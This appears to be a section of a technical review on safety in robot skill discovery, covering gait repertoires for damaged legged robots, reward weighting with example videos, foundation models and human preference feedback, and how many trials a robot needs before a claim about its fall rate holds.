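The argument that a large repertoire makes a robot safer goes back to *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014). Before the six-legged robot walked, a search in simulation collected about 13,000 fast gaits of many different kinds, sorted by how much each leg touches the ground. When the robot was damaged, it tried the most promising gait, measured its speed and revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped once it found a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed it still predicted for any gait.

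The robot typically found a working gait in about a minute, after eight trials, without a diagnosis of the damage. This held when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, and when two legs were missing. In those conditions, a standard gait reached about 0.04 metres per second, while the new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second.

The Imperial team gave URSA the same kind of search, with eight trials. On the real A1, it beat the comparison methods in three of five damage scenarios. This is weak evidence, because each result comes from two runs, and one of two equally good methods would win at least three of five scenarios half the time. In simulation, URSA with every skill available came first in five of nine scenarios. It tended to do well when an upper-leg joint failed, but DOMiNiC's eight gaits did better when whole legs failed. One reason is that a single network produces all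 of URSA's skills, so many rely on the same legs.

A clear advantage of a repertoire is that nobody has to list the possible injuries, because the robot searches its own gaits. The usual alternative, which *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes in recent projects, is to build faults into training so that one policy learns to cope with them. Somebody has to choose those faults, and *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that practising on a predefined set does not fully prepare a robot for failures outside it.

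The search is risky because each trial is a real run on a damaged body, and URSA's safety critic learned from an intact one. A gait that is stable on four legs may topple the robot on three, and the critic's training data included nothing from which to predict this. A varied set of gaits can help a robot get home after an accident, but the eight trials could cause another accident, which would be more serious on a staircase than on a laboratory floor.

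### Learning in simulation first

Three other projects avoided real falls during learning by training in simulation and moving the finished skills to a robot.

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, dealt with the tendency of LSD and METRA to make every skill as fast as possible, which most hardware can't tolerate. In their method, the length of *z* sets how far the robot should go. The reward for each step is

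$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma\,\|N(\phi(s') - \phi(s)) - z\|^2}$$

where *N* is the number of steps in an episode, σ is a scaling factor and φ maps states to points, as in LSD. The reward is highest when the movement matches *z* exactly. If *z* has a length of 10, a pace that would cover 30 units scores worse than one that would cover 10, whereas LSD would always pay more for the faster one. In simulation, the skills ranged from slow to fast, while almost all of LSD's and METRA's were fast. The simulated robot could slow down and stop at a target that LSD's robot kept overshooting.

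However, φ only guarantees that the robot travels *at least* as far as *z* requires. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge that every skill could cover a long distance and still satisfy the constraint. They found that this did not happen, because penalties for energy use, jerky motion and unwanted contact biased the robot towards keeping still. Elsewhere they describe those penalties as needed only for smoother and better-looking motion. That seems to understate the penalties' role, since by their own account the penalties also keep the robot from moving fast during skills meant to be slow.

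*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) gave people more control over how a robot's skills vary. A user divides the robot's state into parts, such as position, turning rate, height and tilt, and assigns a discovery method to each. METRA suits position, which has no upper limit, while DIAYN suits tilt, which has one. Each part gets its own section of *z*, so an operator can command the robot to crouch and turn at the same time.

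Training used fixed penalties for things like excessive torque, and a "style" reward for standing calmly with the body level. The policy receives the style reward's weight as an input, so an operator can adjust it to keep the robot closer to its safe stance when necessary. In simulation, the style reward reduced contacts between the thighs and the surroundings from 4.04% of steps to 0.03%, and contacts of the main body from 0.46% to zero. The skills also became easier to tell apart, so in this case the added safety did not reduce variety. Part of the improvement is unsurprising because the style reward heavily penalizes those contacts, and an operator who turns its weight down also weakens that protection.

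The method worked much less well when the robot had to deal with objects. When the researchers rewarded variety in the position of a 10-kilogram box, the simulated robot often pushed it by colliding with it hard. The robot also did not learn to avoid obstacles in a space full of them. For walking, the researchers could draw on penalties for bad walking developed over years, but nobody had written equivalent penalties for handling a box.

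The third project is the set of 100 skills that Cui and colleagues trained in simulation and then tried on a real A1.

| | Where the robot learned | What the real robot did |
|---|---|---|
| *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* | On the real A1 | Learned varied gaits, then adapted to five kinds of damage |
| Atanassov and colleagues | In simulation | An ANYmal, a larger robot dog, reached two targets in succession and stopped at them |
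| Cathomen and colleagues | In simulation | An ANYmal-D performed skills that a person selected, such as walking while tilting its body |
| Cui and colleagues | In simulation | An A1 performed a selection of skills, with no success rate given |

Learning in simulation is clearly safer than learning on a real robot. We don't know whether the skills learned there are safer when a real robot uses them, because these hardware tests show what the robots can do but don't measure how often they fall. *SafeMind* (2026) argues more generally that penalties and constraints in training can't ensure that a legged robot respects its limits once it misjudges the terrain, meets unfamiliar friction or gets its sensor readings late. URSA's robot learned with real friction and real delays, but on only one floor.

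### Could the robot learn what is unsafe?

The Imperial team would like a later version to learn its safety boundaries from data, so that it can cope with changing surroundings. Learned boundaries could cover hazards that a limit on tilt does not, such as an overheating motor or the top of a staircase, but the data may have to include accidents.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, analysed a simple version of the problem. An agent faces a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage, and discards each machine the first time it does harm. If a machine does harm with probability μ per pull, discovering this takes 1/μ pulls on average. Suppose that 20 of URSA's 512 skills were dangerous, and each damaged the robot in one run out of ten. If the robot discarded each skill after its first accident,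 it would run dangerous skills about 200 times and have 20 accidents before eliminating them all. Castellano and colleagues prove that such a learner can limit its exposure, but accept that some unsafe events are unavoidable without a model to predict them. A robot could have fewer accidents by generalising from one bad skill to similar ones, though it might then discard good skills too.

People can also stage failures for a robot to learn from. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a world model on a mixture of successes, random movements and deliberately unsafe demonstrations, and a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. The robot then learned to avoid states that lead to failure by practising inside the world model, with no further accidents. This works for hazards that are hard to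 put into a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) also reports fewer collisions, in simulation and on real robots, when training includes failures as well as successes. However, people can't stage serious accidents, such as a robot falling on a child, to collect training examples.

Even a modest statistical assurance about a learned safety filter requires recorded failures. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a standard method to set the filter's threshold so that it accepts an unsafe action with a probability of at most δ. The method requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions that were not used in training, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

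A filter can meet such a limit and still be useless if it blocks most safe actions. Mootz and colleagues show that whether it does depends on what information the robot's internal representation keeps. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same representation, the filter has to treat them alike. URSA's two-number skill space would therefore be a poor basis for a learned boundary, because the crouching robot and the upside-down robot could have the same two numbers.

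The guarantee assumes that the recorded failures come from the same distribution as the ones the robot will meet in use. A simulator could produce 99 falls in seconds, but they would support a 1% limit for the simulated robot and provide little evidence about a real one on a wet floor.

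## Steering skill learning with example videos and foundation models

For AMBIDEX and the A1, unsafe states were defined by numerical limits on quantities such as force and tilt. Some preferences are harder to define this way. Most people can tell a running robot from a rolling one at a glance, but a formula for the difference has to cover every posture that might count as rolling. Several research teams therefore score the robot's behavior using examples or a model that others have already trained, then use the scores to change which behaviors the variety reward encourages. They ran all of their experiments in simulation.

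### Four videos to follow and four to avoid

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, introduced a method called DoDont. The team, which is not the one behind AMBIDEX, comes from the South Korean university KAIST and the games company KRAFTON. It built on METRA, the method that rewards a robot for reaching states that take many steps to reach. DoDont works as follows:

1. People collect eight videos, four of wanted behaviour ("do's") and four of unwanted behaviour ("don'ts"). The videos need no record of the motor commands.
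2. A program cuts the videos into pairs of adjacent frames and labels each pair 1 if it comes from a do and 0 if it comes from a don't. A pair can show which way the robot is moving, which a single frame often can't.
3. A network, the classifier, learns to estimate the probability *p* that a pair comes from a do.
4. The team freezes the classifier and starts skill discovery, multiplying METRA's reward for every step by *p*.

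The reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* is then

$$r = p(s,s')\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

where φ and *z* have the same meaning as in METRA. Suppose that rolling carries a robot faster than running does. With invented numbers:

| What the robot does | METRA's reward per step | Classifier's score *p* | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Runs upright | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
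| Stands still, upright | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under METRA alone, the robot receives a total reward of 180 for 200 steps of rolling and 120 for 200 steps of running, so it learns to roll. With the classifier, it receives 36 for rolling and 108 for running.

Standing still earns nothing, however good the posture looks, because the program multiplies the reward by the score. If it added the score instead, someone would have to find the right scale. With the score scaled up tenfold, standing still would earn 9.0 and running 9.6, so the robot would gain little by moving. With the score scaled down to 0.3 times its size, rolling would again earn more than running, 0.96 to 0.87. Kim and colleagues tried several scales in one experiment, and none worked as well as multiplying, though they think careful tuning might have closed the gap.

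They also tried using *p* to limit how far apart φ may place two neighbouring states, which is mathematically almost the same. This worked less well, because the classifier has no effect on the policy until φ has adapted to it. The simulated robot ran worse at first and took a long time to stand up again.

### What the robots learned

In the first test, the "do" videos showed a robot running and the "don't" videos showed random movements. METRA's simulated quadruped mostly learned to roll, while DoDont's ran upright and covered more ground. It ran in every direction, although the videos showed only a few, so it had not simply copied them. With only one video of each kind, it still learned to run in several directions. In another test, the "don't" videos showed rolling or flipping, and DoDont's robots learned to run without doing either.

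Kim and colleagues also tested whether the unwanted examples matter, by raising every score below 0.5 to 0.5. In the example above, rolling would then earn 0.45, only slightly less than running. The quadruped again did badly at first and took much longer to learn to run. This shows that low scores are useful, but it doesn't show what would happen without any don't videos, because the classifier had still learned from them.

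The team also compared DoDont with METRA weighted by a hand-written reward in place of the classifier. The results depended on how complicated the wish was:

- To keep a robot out of the left half of the floor, a person wrote a weight of 1 for the right half and 0 for the left. This worked better than DoDont, which also avoided most of the hazardous half. METRA without any guidance explored both halves.
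- To make a two-legged robot run without flipping, a person wrote a running reward minus a flipping penalty. This worked worse than DoDont. The body pitches as the robot runs, which sometimes set off the flipping penalty and discouraged running.
- To make a robot arm do six kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, a person added up six rewards. The arm did not learn the tasks well, while DoDont's completed more of them than METRA's. However, DoDont's do's in this test were a whole existing dataset of demonstrations, far more than four videos.

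A forbidden area is easy to define with coordinates, so a video only adds a risk of misinterpretation. Videos are more useful when people want to specify how the robot moves.

### Sentences in place of videos

In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) replaced the videos with written instructions. Their method, FoG, gets its scores from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. FoG multiplies METRA's reward by 1 if the new state is desirable and by a smaller number, α, if it isn't. The team usually set α to 0.

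If the robot's state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short program to score it. For a simulated cheetah that should not flip, the program checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. People can read and check such a program, unlike DoDont's classifier. Checking is worthwhile because the program that Yang and colleagues print returns 1 when the robot *has* flipped. Somebody had to swap the values before using it as a score, or training would have rewarded only flipping.

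If the robot has only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in the same mathematical space. The score is 1 if the image is closer to "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" than to "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". In this test, METRA's robot flipped in more than 70% of episodes and DoDont's in more than 35%, while FoG's flipped least often. All three covered similar amounts of ground.

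FoG also kept robots mostly out of hazardous areas, which its text prompts described by floor colour. A hand-written weight again did better, but FoG can handle preferences that nobody knows how to write as a formula. When FoG was asked for a "twisted" humanoid, ten people comparing videos judged its robot more twisted than METRA's 90% of the time.

FoG struggled to satisfy two preferences at once. When Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah not to flip and to stay out of the right-hand area, it stopped flipping but still entered the area. They found that combining preferences can restrict exploration so much that a robot satisfies only one of them, or ignores them all and stands still. This is a serious limitation because a household robot would need to satisfy dozens.

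### Starting from recorded human movement

Guidance matters more for a body with many joints, because most of the ways it can move are useless. The simulated human body in Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, needs an action of 69 numbers at every step. When trained with METRA, it learned to move its arms, legs and head at random. Their method, RGSD, starts from 20 motion-capture clips of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching.

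Before the robot moves at all, a network learns to turn each pose into a direction, as if every pose pointed to a place on a globe. Training pulls together poses from the same clip and pushes apart poses from different clips, until each clip has a direction of its own. The reward is then

$$r = C + \kappa\,\mu(s)^{\top} z$$

where μ(*s*) is the direction for the current pose, *z* is the direction the program has asked for, and *C* and κ are constants. The product is largest when the two directions match. If *z* is the direction of a clip, the robot earns most by imitating that clip. If *z* lies between clips, the robot has to find a movement that fits there. Training does both at once, with 70% of the simulated robots imitating and the rest exploring. An episode ends when a robot falls or, during imitation, strays too far from the clip.

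The robot reproduced the clips to within about 8 centimetres per body part and learned variations on them. The sidestepping and backward clips contain no turns, but the robot learned to turn while moving in those ways. When it had to move backwards to reach a goal in front of it, it took a long detour and kept moving backwards.

RGSD has no examples of what the robot should not do, so its safety depends on which clips people choose and how far the variations drift from them. Four of the 20 clips are martial-arts punches at fixed targets, and the robot learned to aim punches at other targets. The person who approved those clips would not have seen where the new punches land. An operator can keep the robot closer to the clips by choosing values of *z* near the clips' directions, but then gets less variety.

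A newer method from the same laboratory replaces the clips with the rules of a game. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that varied clips take a lot of work to prepare and largely determine what the robot learns. They had simulated robots compete against earlier versions of themselves, while a DIAYN-style reward kept the skills distinct. Two simulated Unitree G1 humanoids learned to box from a rule that rewarded blows to the opponent's head or torso. Each had only a handful of skills, so a person could easily review them one at a time. But that review could miss the effects of switching between skills. When a robot switched to another skill from one that left it leaning back, it punched much harder than usual.

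### A low weight is not a ban

DoDont and FoG reduce the reward for unwanted behaviour. Unlike AMBIDEX's safety constraint, they set no limit on risk, and even a weight of zero only removes the reward, without penalising the robot.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step on safe ground and nothing in a hazardous patch, which it can cross in 10 steps or walk around in 40. In a 200-step episode, crossing earns 190 × 0.6 = 114. Walking around earns 160 × 0.6 = 96, plus 6 for the progress made on the detour, for a total of 102. Crossing earns more, even though the weight for the patch is as low as it can be.

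Weighting also creates a loophole that METRA doesn't have. Under METRA, a robot that travels out and back earns no net reward, because the return trip cancels the gain from the trip out. With DoDont's weights, a low score shrinks losses as well as gains. If a robot runs outward with a score of 0.9 and gains 5.4, then rolls back with a score of 0.2, it loses only 1.2. It could repeat this for a net gain of 4.2 per lap. Running straight on would earn more, so the loophole would matter mainly where space is limited. The published experiments show no sign of it.

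The best measurements of how well ideal weights work come from Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*. Their method weights METRA's reward using labels of "good", "neutral" or "bad" on short pieces of behaviour. For comparison, they also wrote perfect weights by hand and measured how much of the floor area that the robot visited was safe:

| Task | METRA, no weights | Perfect weights |
|---|---|---|
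| Ant robot, stay in the northern half | 20.4% | 92.6% |
| Ant robot, stay within a set area | 23.9% | 94.3% |
| Robot in a benchmark course with hazards | 28.3% | 37.0% |

The measure counts each square of floor once, no matter how long the robot was there, so it doesn't reflect time spent in danger. Still, the robots entered forbidden areas even though all the scores in the right-hand column were correct, and perfect weights barely helped on the hazard course.

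Lowering the weight further can backfire. When Yang and colleagues trained a quadruped not to flip, the robot still flipped in just under 20% of episodes with α at 0, and it stayed close to where it started. Raising α to 0.1 eliminated the flips, and the robot explored much more. With α at 0, a robot on its back probably gets no guidance about how to move, because it receives no reward whatever it does. With α at 0.1, it still receives a small reward for making progress.

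Weights also give no protection during training, because a robot has to roll before it can find out that rolling pays badly.

### When the scores are wrong

In the table of invented numbers, running earns more than rolling as long as the classifier scores rolling below 0.6. At 0.7, rolling would earn 0.63 per step and running 0.54, so the robot would learn to roll. The classifier therefore needs to score movements accurately even when they may not be in its training data. Skill discovery is designed to produce such movements constantly, and training reinforces any that the classifier scores too highly.

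Yang and colleagues saw this happen when they tested DoDont. They trained its classifier to more than 97% accuracy on the example videos, but it had learned to use the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture. It later gave high scores to flipped robots unlike any in the videos.

This was not a fair repeat of the original experiments. METRA needs a coloured floor to learn directions from camera images, and Kim and colleagues had foreseen that the classifier might exploit the colours. In their tests of running and flipping, they showed the classifier a plain floor and gave the policy exact measurements instead of images. Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the policy images of the coloured floor, and took the example videos from robots they had trained with FoG. Their result is good evidence of a weakness in learned classifiers, but weaker evidence that FoG is the better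 method.

FoG's scores contain errors too. When the team reversed some of them at random, the cheetah flipped more often but still covered about as much ground. Random errors are less harmful than consistent ones because they affect good and bad postures alike. A classifier that always mistakes a particular bad posture for a good one keeps rewarding the robot for it.

One remedy is to keep collecting new labels as the robot learns. COLLIE selects for labelling the pieces of behaviour that differ most from those already labelled, and scores each new state by its distance from the nearest good, neutral and bad examples. When the task was to stay within a set area, 80.9% of the floor that its robot visited was safe, compared with 36.7% for a version of DoDont that learned from labels collected during training. The two were nearly equal when the task was to stay north.

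Luan and colleagues prove that the category COLLIE rates most likely is wrong at most about twice as often as the best possible rule. If the best rule were wrong 5% of the time, COLLIE would be wrong no more than 9.6% of the time. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of randomly drawn labels. COLLIE typically had 40, which it had selected for being unusual, so the proof offers little assurance about the actual robot.

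Like DIAYN's reward, scores based on images can miss how much force a robot uses, so the robot would still need force limits like AMBIDEX's. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring one state at a time may miss problems in how a movement unfolds.

### How much work people still do

These methods reduce the amount of reward design, but they need other work that is easy to overlook:

| Method | What people supply | What else it took |
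|---|---|---|
| DoDont | Usually four videos of each kind | Robots already trained to perform the wanted behaviour |
| FoG, with measurements | A description of the robot's state and a written request | Checking and adapting the program |
| FoG, with images | Two sentences | Choosing α, and running CLIP throughout training |
| COLLIE | 40 labels, or 100 when the robot learns from images | Hand-written rules, which stood in for a human labeller |
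| RGSD | 20 motion-capture clips | Recording people's movements |
| Game-guided discovery | The rules of a game | A scoring system for each game |

To make the "do" videos for DoDont's walking robots, Kim and colleagues trained expert policies on the task's own reward for more than two million steps and then filmed the results. The videos were meant to replace such a reward, but someone had already written one for running before DoDont learned to run from videos. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the method took more effort than the figure of eight videos suggests.

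A person could make videos of desired behaviour by steering a real robot and filming it, at least when people know how to produce that behaviour by remote control. Videos of undesired behaviour are harder to make this way, because falling or rolling could damage the robot. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary videos, or videos made by generative models, might eventually replace these recordings. Such videos would differ from the robot's own camera images much more than the videos in their experiments did, making it harder for the classifier to score the robot correctly.

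## People judging skills during learning and before use

People can use videos and written requests to show what they want before the robot has done anything. But a robot that discovers its own skills will also do things that nobody thought to film or forbid, and people can only object to those after seeing them. People's judgements can still change the skills if they watch while the robot is learning, and if they watch afterwards, they can decide which skills it may use.

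### Choosing the better of two clips

In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) of Deakin University in Australia use human feedback during learning. Their method, HaSD, relies on preference comparisons, in which a person looks at two short clips of robot behaviour and picks the better one, without having to write a formula or give a demonstration. The team gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. This works, but most people would prefer the robot to hold the glass in its hand, and they could choose between the two clips at a glance.

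HaSD turns these choices into a reward by training a network to score every step. Adding up the scores in each clip gives two totals, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The correction is small if the person picks the first clip, because the model already gave it the higher probability. It is nearly three times as large if the person picks the second, which the model gave only 27%.

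Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of −9 and −10 also give 73%, so a comparison records which clip is better but not whether either is acceptable. Someone choosing between a robot hitting a wall and a robot hitting a child can only record that hitting the wall is better.

### How much the judgements count

HaSD adds the learned score to the reward from LSD, the method that pays a robot for changing its state as much as possible:

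$$r = \alpha\,\hat r(s,a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

where *r̂* is the learned score for taking action *a* in state *s*, and α sets how much it counts against variety. Suppose a step across a hazard earns 1.0 for variety and a learned score of −2, while a step around it earns 0.6 for variety and a learned score of 1. With these invented numbers:

| α | Across the hazard | Around it | What training favours |
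|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Crossing |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Crossing |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Going around |
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.6 | Going around |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Crossing, more strongly than at 0 |

Because HaSD adds the score, a bad step can lose the robot points, which can't happen with DoDont's weights. But somebody has to find a suitable α. Most of the team's experiments used 0.2, and in this example halving that value makes the robot cross the hazard again. The team therefore also built α-HaSD, in which the policy receives α as an extra input. It trains with five values between 0 and 1, and a user picks one afterwards. Higher values gave safer skills that covered less ground.

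### What HaSD achieved in simulation

The first test took place in a circular room with four hazardous areas. The "robot" was a point that could move freely and sensed only its own position. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while HaSD's covered most of the safe floor and largely avoided the hazards.

A second controller then learned to reach random goals by choosing among the skills, without any information about the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues compared HaSD with LSD and with two versions of SMERL, a method that first learns to score well and then varies how it does so:

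| Skills from | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. This is a good result because the skills made the robot somewhat more cautious, even though the controller was not given the reason for their caution. But the robot still entered hazards. It entered them less often with SMERL with preferences, but missed almost a third of the goals.

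The team then used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots and rooms for safety research. In a square room with hazards, HaSD again balanced coverage and safety better than LSD for a simple point robot and a racing car. For an ordinary car and two four-legged robots, LSD hardly learned to move, so it covered little floor and ran into few hazards. In those cases, HaSD depended mostly on the preferences. These runs are therefore little evidence of whether preferences can restrain a walking robot that is good at exploring. In another room, HaSD moved a box to more places than LSD with all five robots, but the preference there was for pushing the box as far as possible, not for safety.

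### Who gave the feedback

The experiments used a formula to make nearly all of these "human" choices. In the circular room, the formula added points for distance from the start and for long steps, and subtracted one point for each step in a hazard. The program then picked the clip with the higher total. This is standard practice and makes experiments repeatable, but it means that somebody had written a reward. The results show that HaSD can recover a known rule from comparisons, but not whether people would apply such a rule consistently, since they can get bored or overlook a brief collision.

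The settings specify ten feedback sessions, each with 128 comparisons for the circular room (1,280 in total) or 280 for Safety Gymnasium (2,800 in total). With only 40 comparisons in the circular room, the skills were about as safe as LSD's, so the feedback had barely improved safety.

In the one test with real people, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They made 1,400 in an hour, about 2.6 seconds each, for the circular room. They compared clips from earlier runs instead of judging the robot as it learned, then trained a scoring network on their choices and used that network to answer the questions during a new run. The results were noisier than those from the formula, but close to them.

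The researchers could work this fast because each clip was a still picture of a path across the floor. A picture is enough to judge a moving point, but it would not show that a robot dog was limping or that an arm was pressing too hard. On video, a 50-step clip from a robot that takes 20 steps a second lasts 2.5 seconds. Watching both clips in 2,800 comparisons would take almost four hours, not counting the time to choose between them.

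### Periods when nobody's judgement counts

HaSD starts with α at zero. The robot trains on variety alone for 30,000 steps in the circular room and 150,000 in Safety Gymnasium, because its early movements are so limited that comparing them would teach the network little. This is sensible in a simulator, where the phase takes up no more than 3% of training. But D'Kitty's whole training on hardware took about 300,000 steps, so a 150,000-step phase without human preferences would take up half of it, including the hours when the robot was clumsiest. A real robot would need other protection during that time, such as D'Kitty's cap on motor power.

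Feedback may also stop early. With ten sessions spaced 50,000 steps apart, the last would come at 600,000 steps, but training in Safety Gymnasium runs for 5 or 10 million steps. The robot would therefore spend at least 88% of training relying on scores learned from its early behaviour. DoDont's classifier, trained on a fixed set of videos, had the same weakness.

People may miss dangerous events even while they are watching. HaSD picks clips at random, and 2,800 comparisons contain 5,600 clips. If one clip in 10,000 showed a dangerous event, there would be a 57% chance that nobody saw one.

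The other weak point is the sign of α. When it is negative, the robot gets more reward for whatever people like least, as in the last row of the table of invented numbers. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that this produces skills contrary to human values and recommend keeping α positive. The learned score captures in detail what people object to, and anyone who controls training can use it to discourage that behavior or to encourage it.

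It is easy to block training with a negative α, but that would not catch every reversal. If a faulty interface recorded each choice the wrong way round, the scores would change sign, and a positive α would steer the robot towards hazards. A simple precaution is to check the trained network against a few clips on which everybody agrees. In α-HaSD, the user's control also needs a lower limit above zero, because zero is a normal setting that ignores people's preferences. The team found that α-HaSD handled untried values inside the trained range but not outside it, so a negative value entered through that control would have unpredictable results.

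### Naming behaviour instead of comparing it

Comparing two clips becomes less useful as the robot's skills grow more varied. If one clip shows running and the other jumping, a person who wants both has no reason to prefer either. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) asked people to label one clip at a time, either naming the type of behaviour or marking it "irrelevant". They prove that a comparison is less likely to be informative as the number of types grows, but a label is not. In a simulated room where the robot had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 sectors, skills trained on comparisons began to miss sectors once there were four.

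A program again supplied most of the feedback. The researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, for a room with four sectors.

Labels suit safety better than comparisons do, because a person can reject a clip outright. But the labels in these experiments mark relevance, not safety. The simulated hopper learned to backflip as well as hop forwards, and a backflip could wreck a real robot. The method also chooses clips so that more than half show wanted behaviour, compared with only 2% of random clips for the hopper. This saves labelling time, but a safety reviewer would want to spend that time on the strange clips. A natural extension would be to add an "unsafe" label and a sampler that looks for clips likely to need it.

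### Watching a finished repertoire

Once training ends, people can try to inspect everything the robot has learned. They can read a short program line by line, but they can inspect a skill inside a neural network only by running it. URSA, the method that taught a Unitree A1 robot dog varied gaits, stores 4,096 points in its repertoire and runs each skill for 12.5 seconds during training. At that length, watching every point once would take about 14 hours. The team aimed for only 512 distinct skills, which would take less than two hours to watch, but the stored points are not sorted into those 512.

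Watching for fourteen hours is tedious but possible. It is much harder on the robot, which has to perform every skill, including the ones that make it fall. In the damage tests, the researchers ran every skill only in simulation because of what *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* calls "the impracticality of executing all skills".

Testing every sequence on a robot is impractical. There are 4,096³, or about 69 billion, ordered sequences of three entries, and at 37.5 seconds each, one robot would need about 82,000 years to run them all. Simulation helps with shorter sequences. With 16,000 simulated robots, as in AMBIDEX's training, running all 16.8 million ordered pairs once at real-time speed would take about seven hours, but the triples would still take five years. Even then, running each pair once would test the switch between entries at only one moment in the stride.

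### What a sample can establish

If reviewers can't watch everything, they can test a random sample and calculate what it implies. D'Kitty fell in one of 20 trials, a rate of 5%, and the usual 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) runs from about 0.1% to 25%. True rates within that range fit the result reasonably well. A true rate of 25% would produce no more than one fall in 20 trials 2.4% of the time, and a true rate of 0.13% would produce at least one fall 2.5% of the time.

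A robot can succeed in every trial of a small test and still be unreliable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, for which the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 83.2%. A robot that fails one time in six could produce that result.

When there are no failures at all, the upper limit is easy to work out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

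$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the exact formula for robot trials, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the shortcut for software. In URSA's case, the cost in robot time would be:

| Trials without a fall | Upper limit on the fall rate | Time at 12.5 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
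| 20 | 14% | 4 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 days |

An hour of testing can show that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of trials, but 1% is a high rate for such short trials. A robot that runs without a break performs 288 of them an hour, so it could still fall almost three times an hour. To show that it falls less than once in 1,000 hours, it would have to run for about 3,000 hours without falling.

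Few robotics papers come near these numbers. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) reports that robot manipulation is usually tested with 10 to 60 trials, often with no statement about statistical validity. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate.

### Why the figure holds only for the conditions tested

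The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the robot will meet later. Real tests violate this assumption in several ways.

The first concerns which skills the robot runs. If each of the 300 trials uses one of 512 skills chosen at random, the 1% limit applies to randomly chosen skills. Like AMBIDEX's limit on average risk, it allows a few bad skills. Five of the 512 could make the robot fall every time without exceeding the limit.

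Trials may also be too similar to count as independent. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous running as causes. Suppose a team runs ten trials on each of 30 floor arrangements, and the arrangement alone determines whether the robot falls. The 300 trials then give only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

The team must also decide beforehand when to stop testing. A robot with a true fall rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test. If the team restarts the count after every failed test without changing the robot, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

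Finally, the surroundings may change. Trials on a dry laboratory floor, however many, are not evidence about a wet one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance over a stated range of objects, lighting, backgrounds and positions, so a reader can see what the figure covers. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that success fell on most tasks when a team at the Toyota Research Institute deliberately altered the normal conditions in which it tested robot arms.

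### How well reviewers notice danger

All these calculations assume that somebody notices each failure. A fall is obvious, but other hazards are easy to miss.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks, each of which could be completed safely or unsafely. In one, the robot had to move a coffee can to a plate, but the can was holding up a bottle. If the robot moved the can straight away, the bottle fell, but the run still passed the ordinary test once the can reached the plate. About 71% of successful runs were unsafe, and a person who checked only whether the robot finished the task would have approved them.

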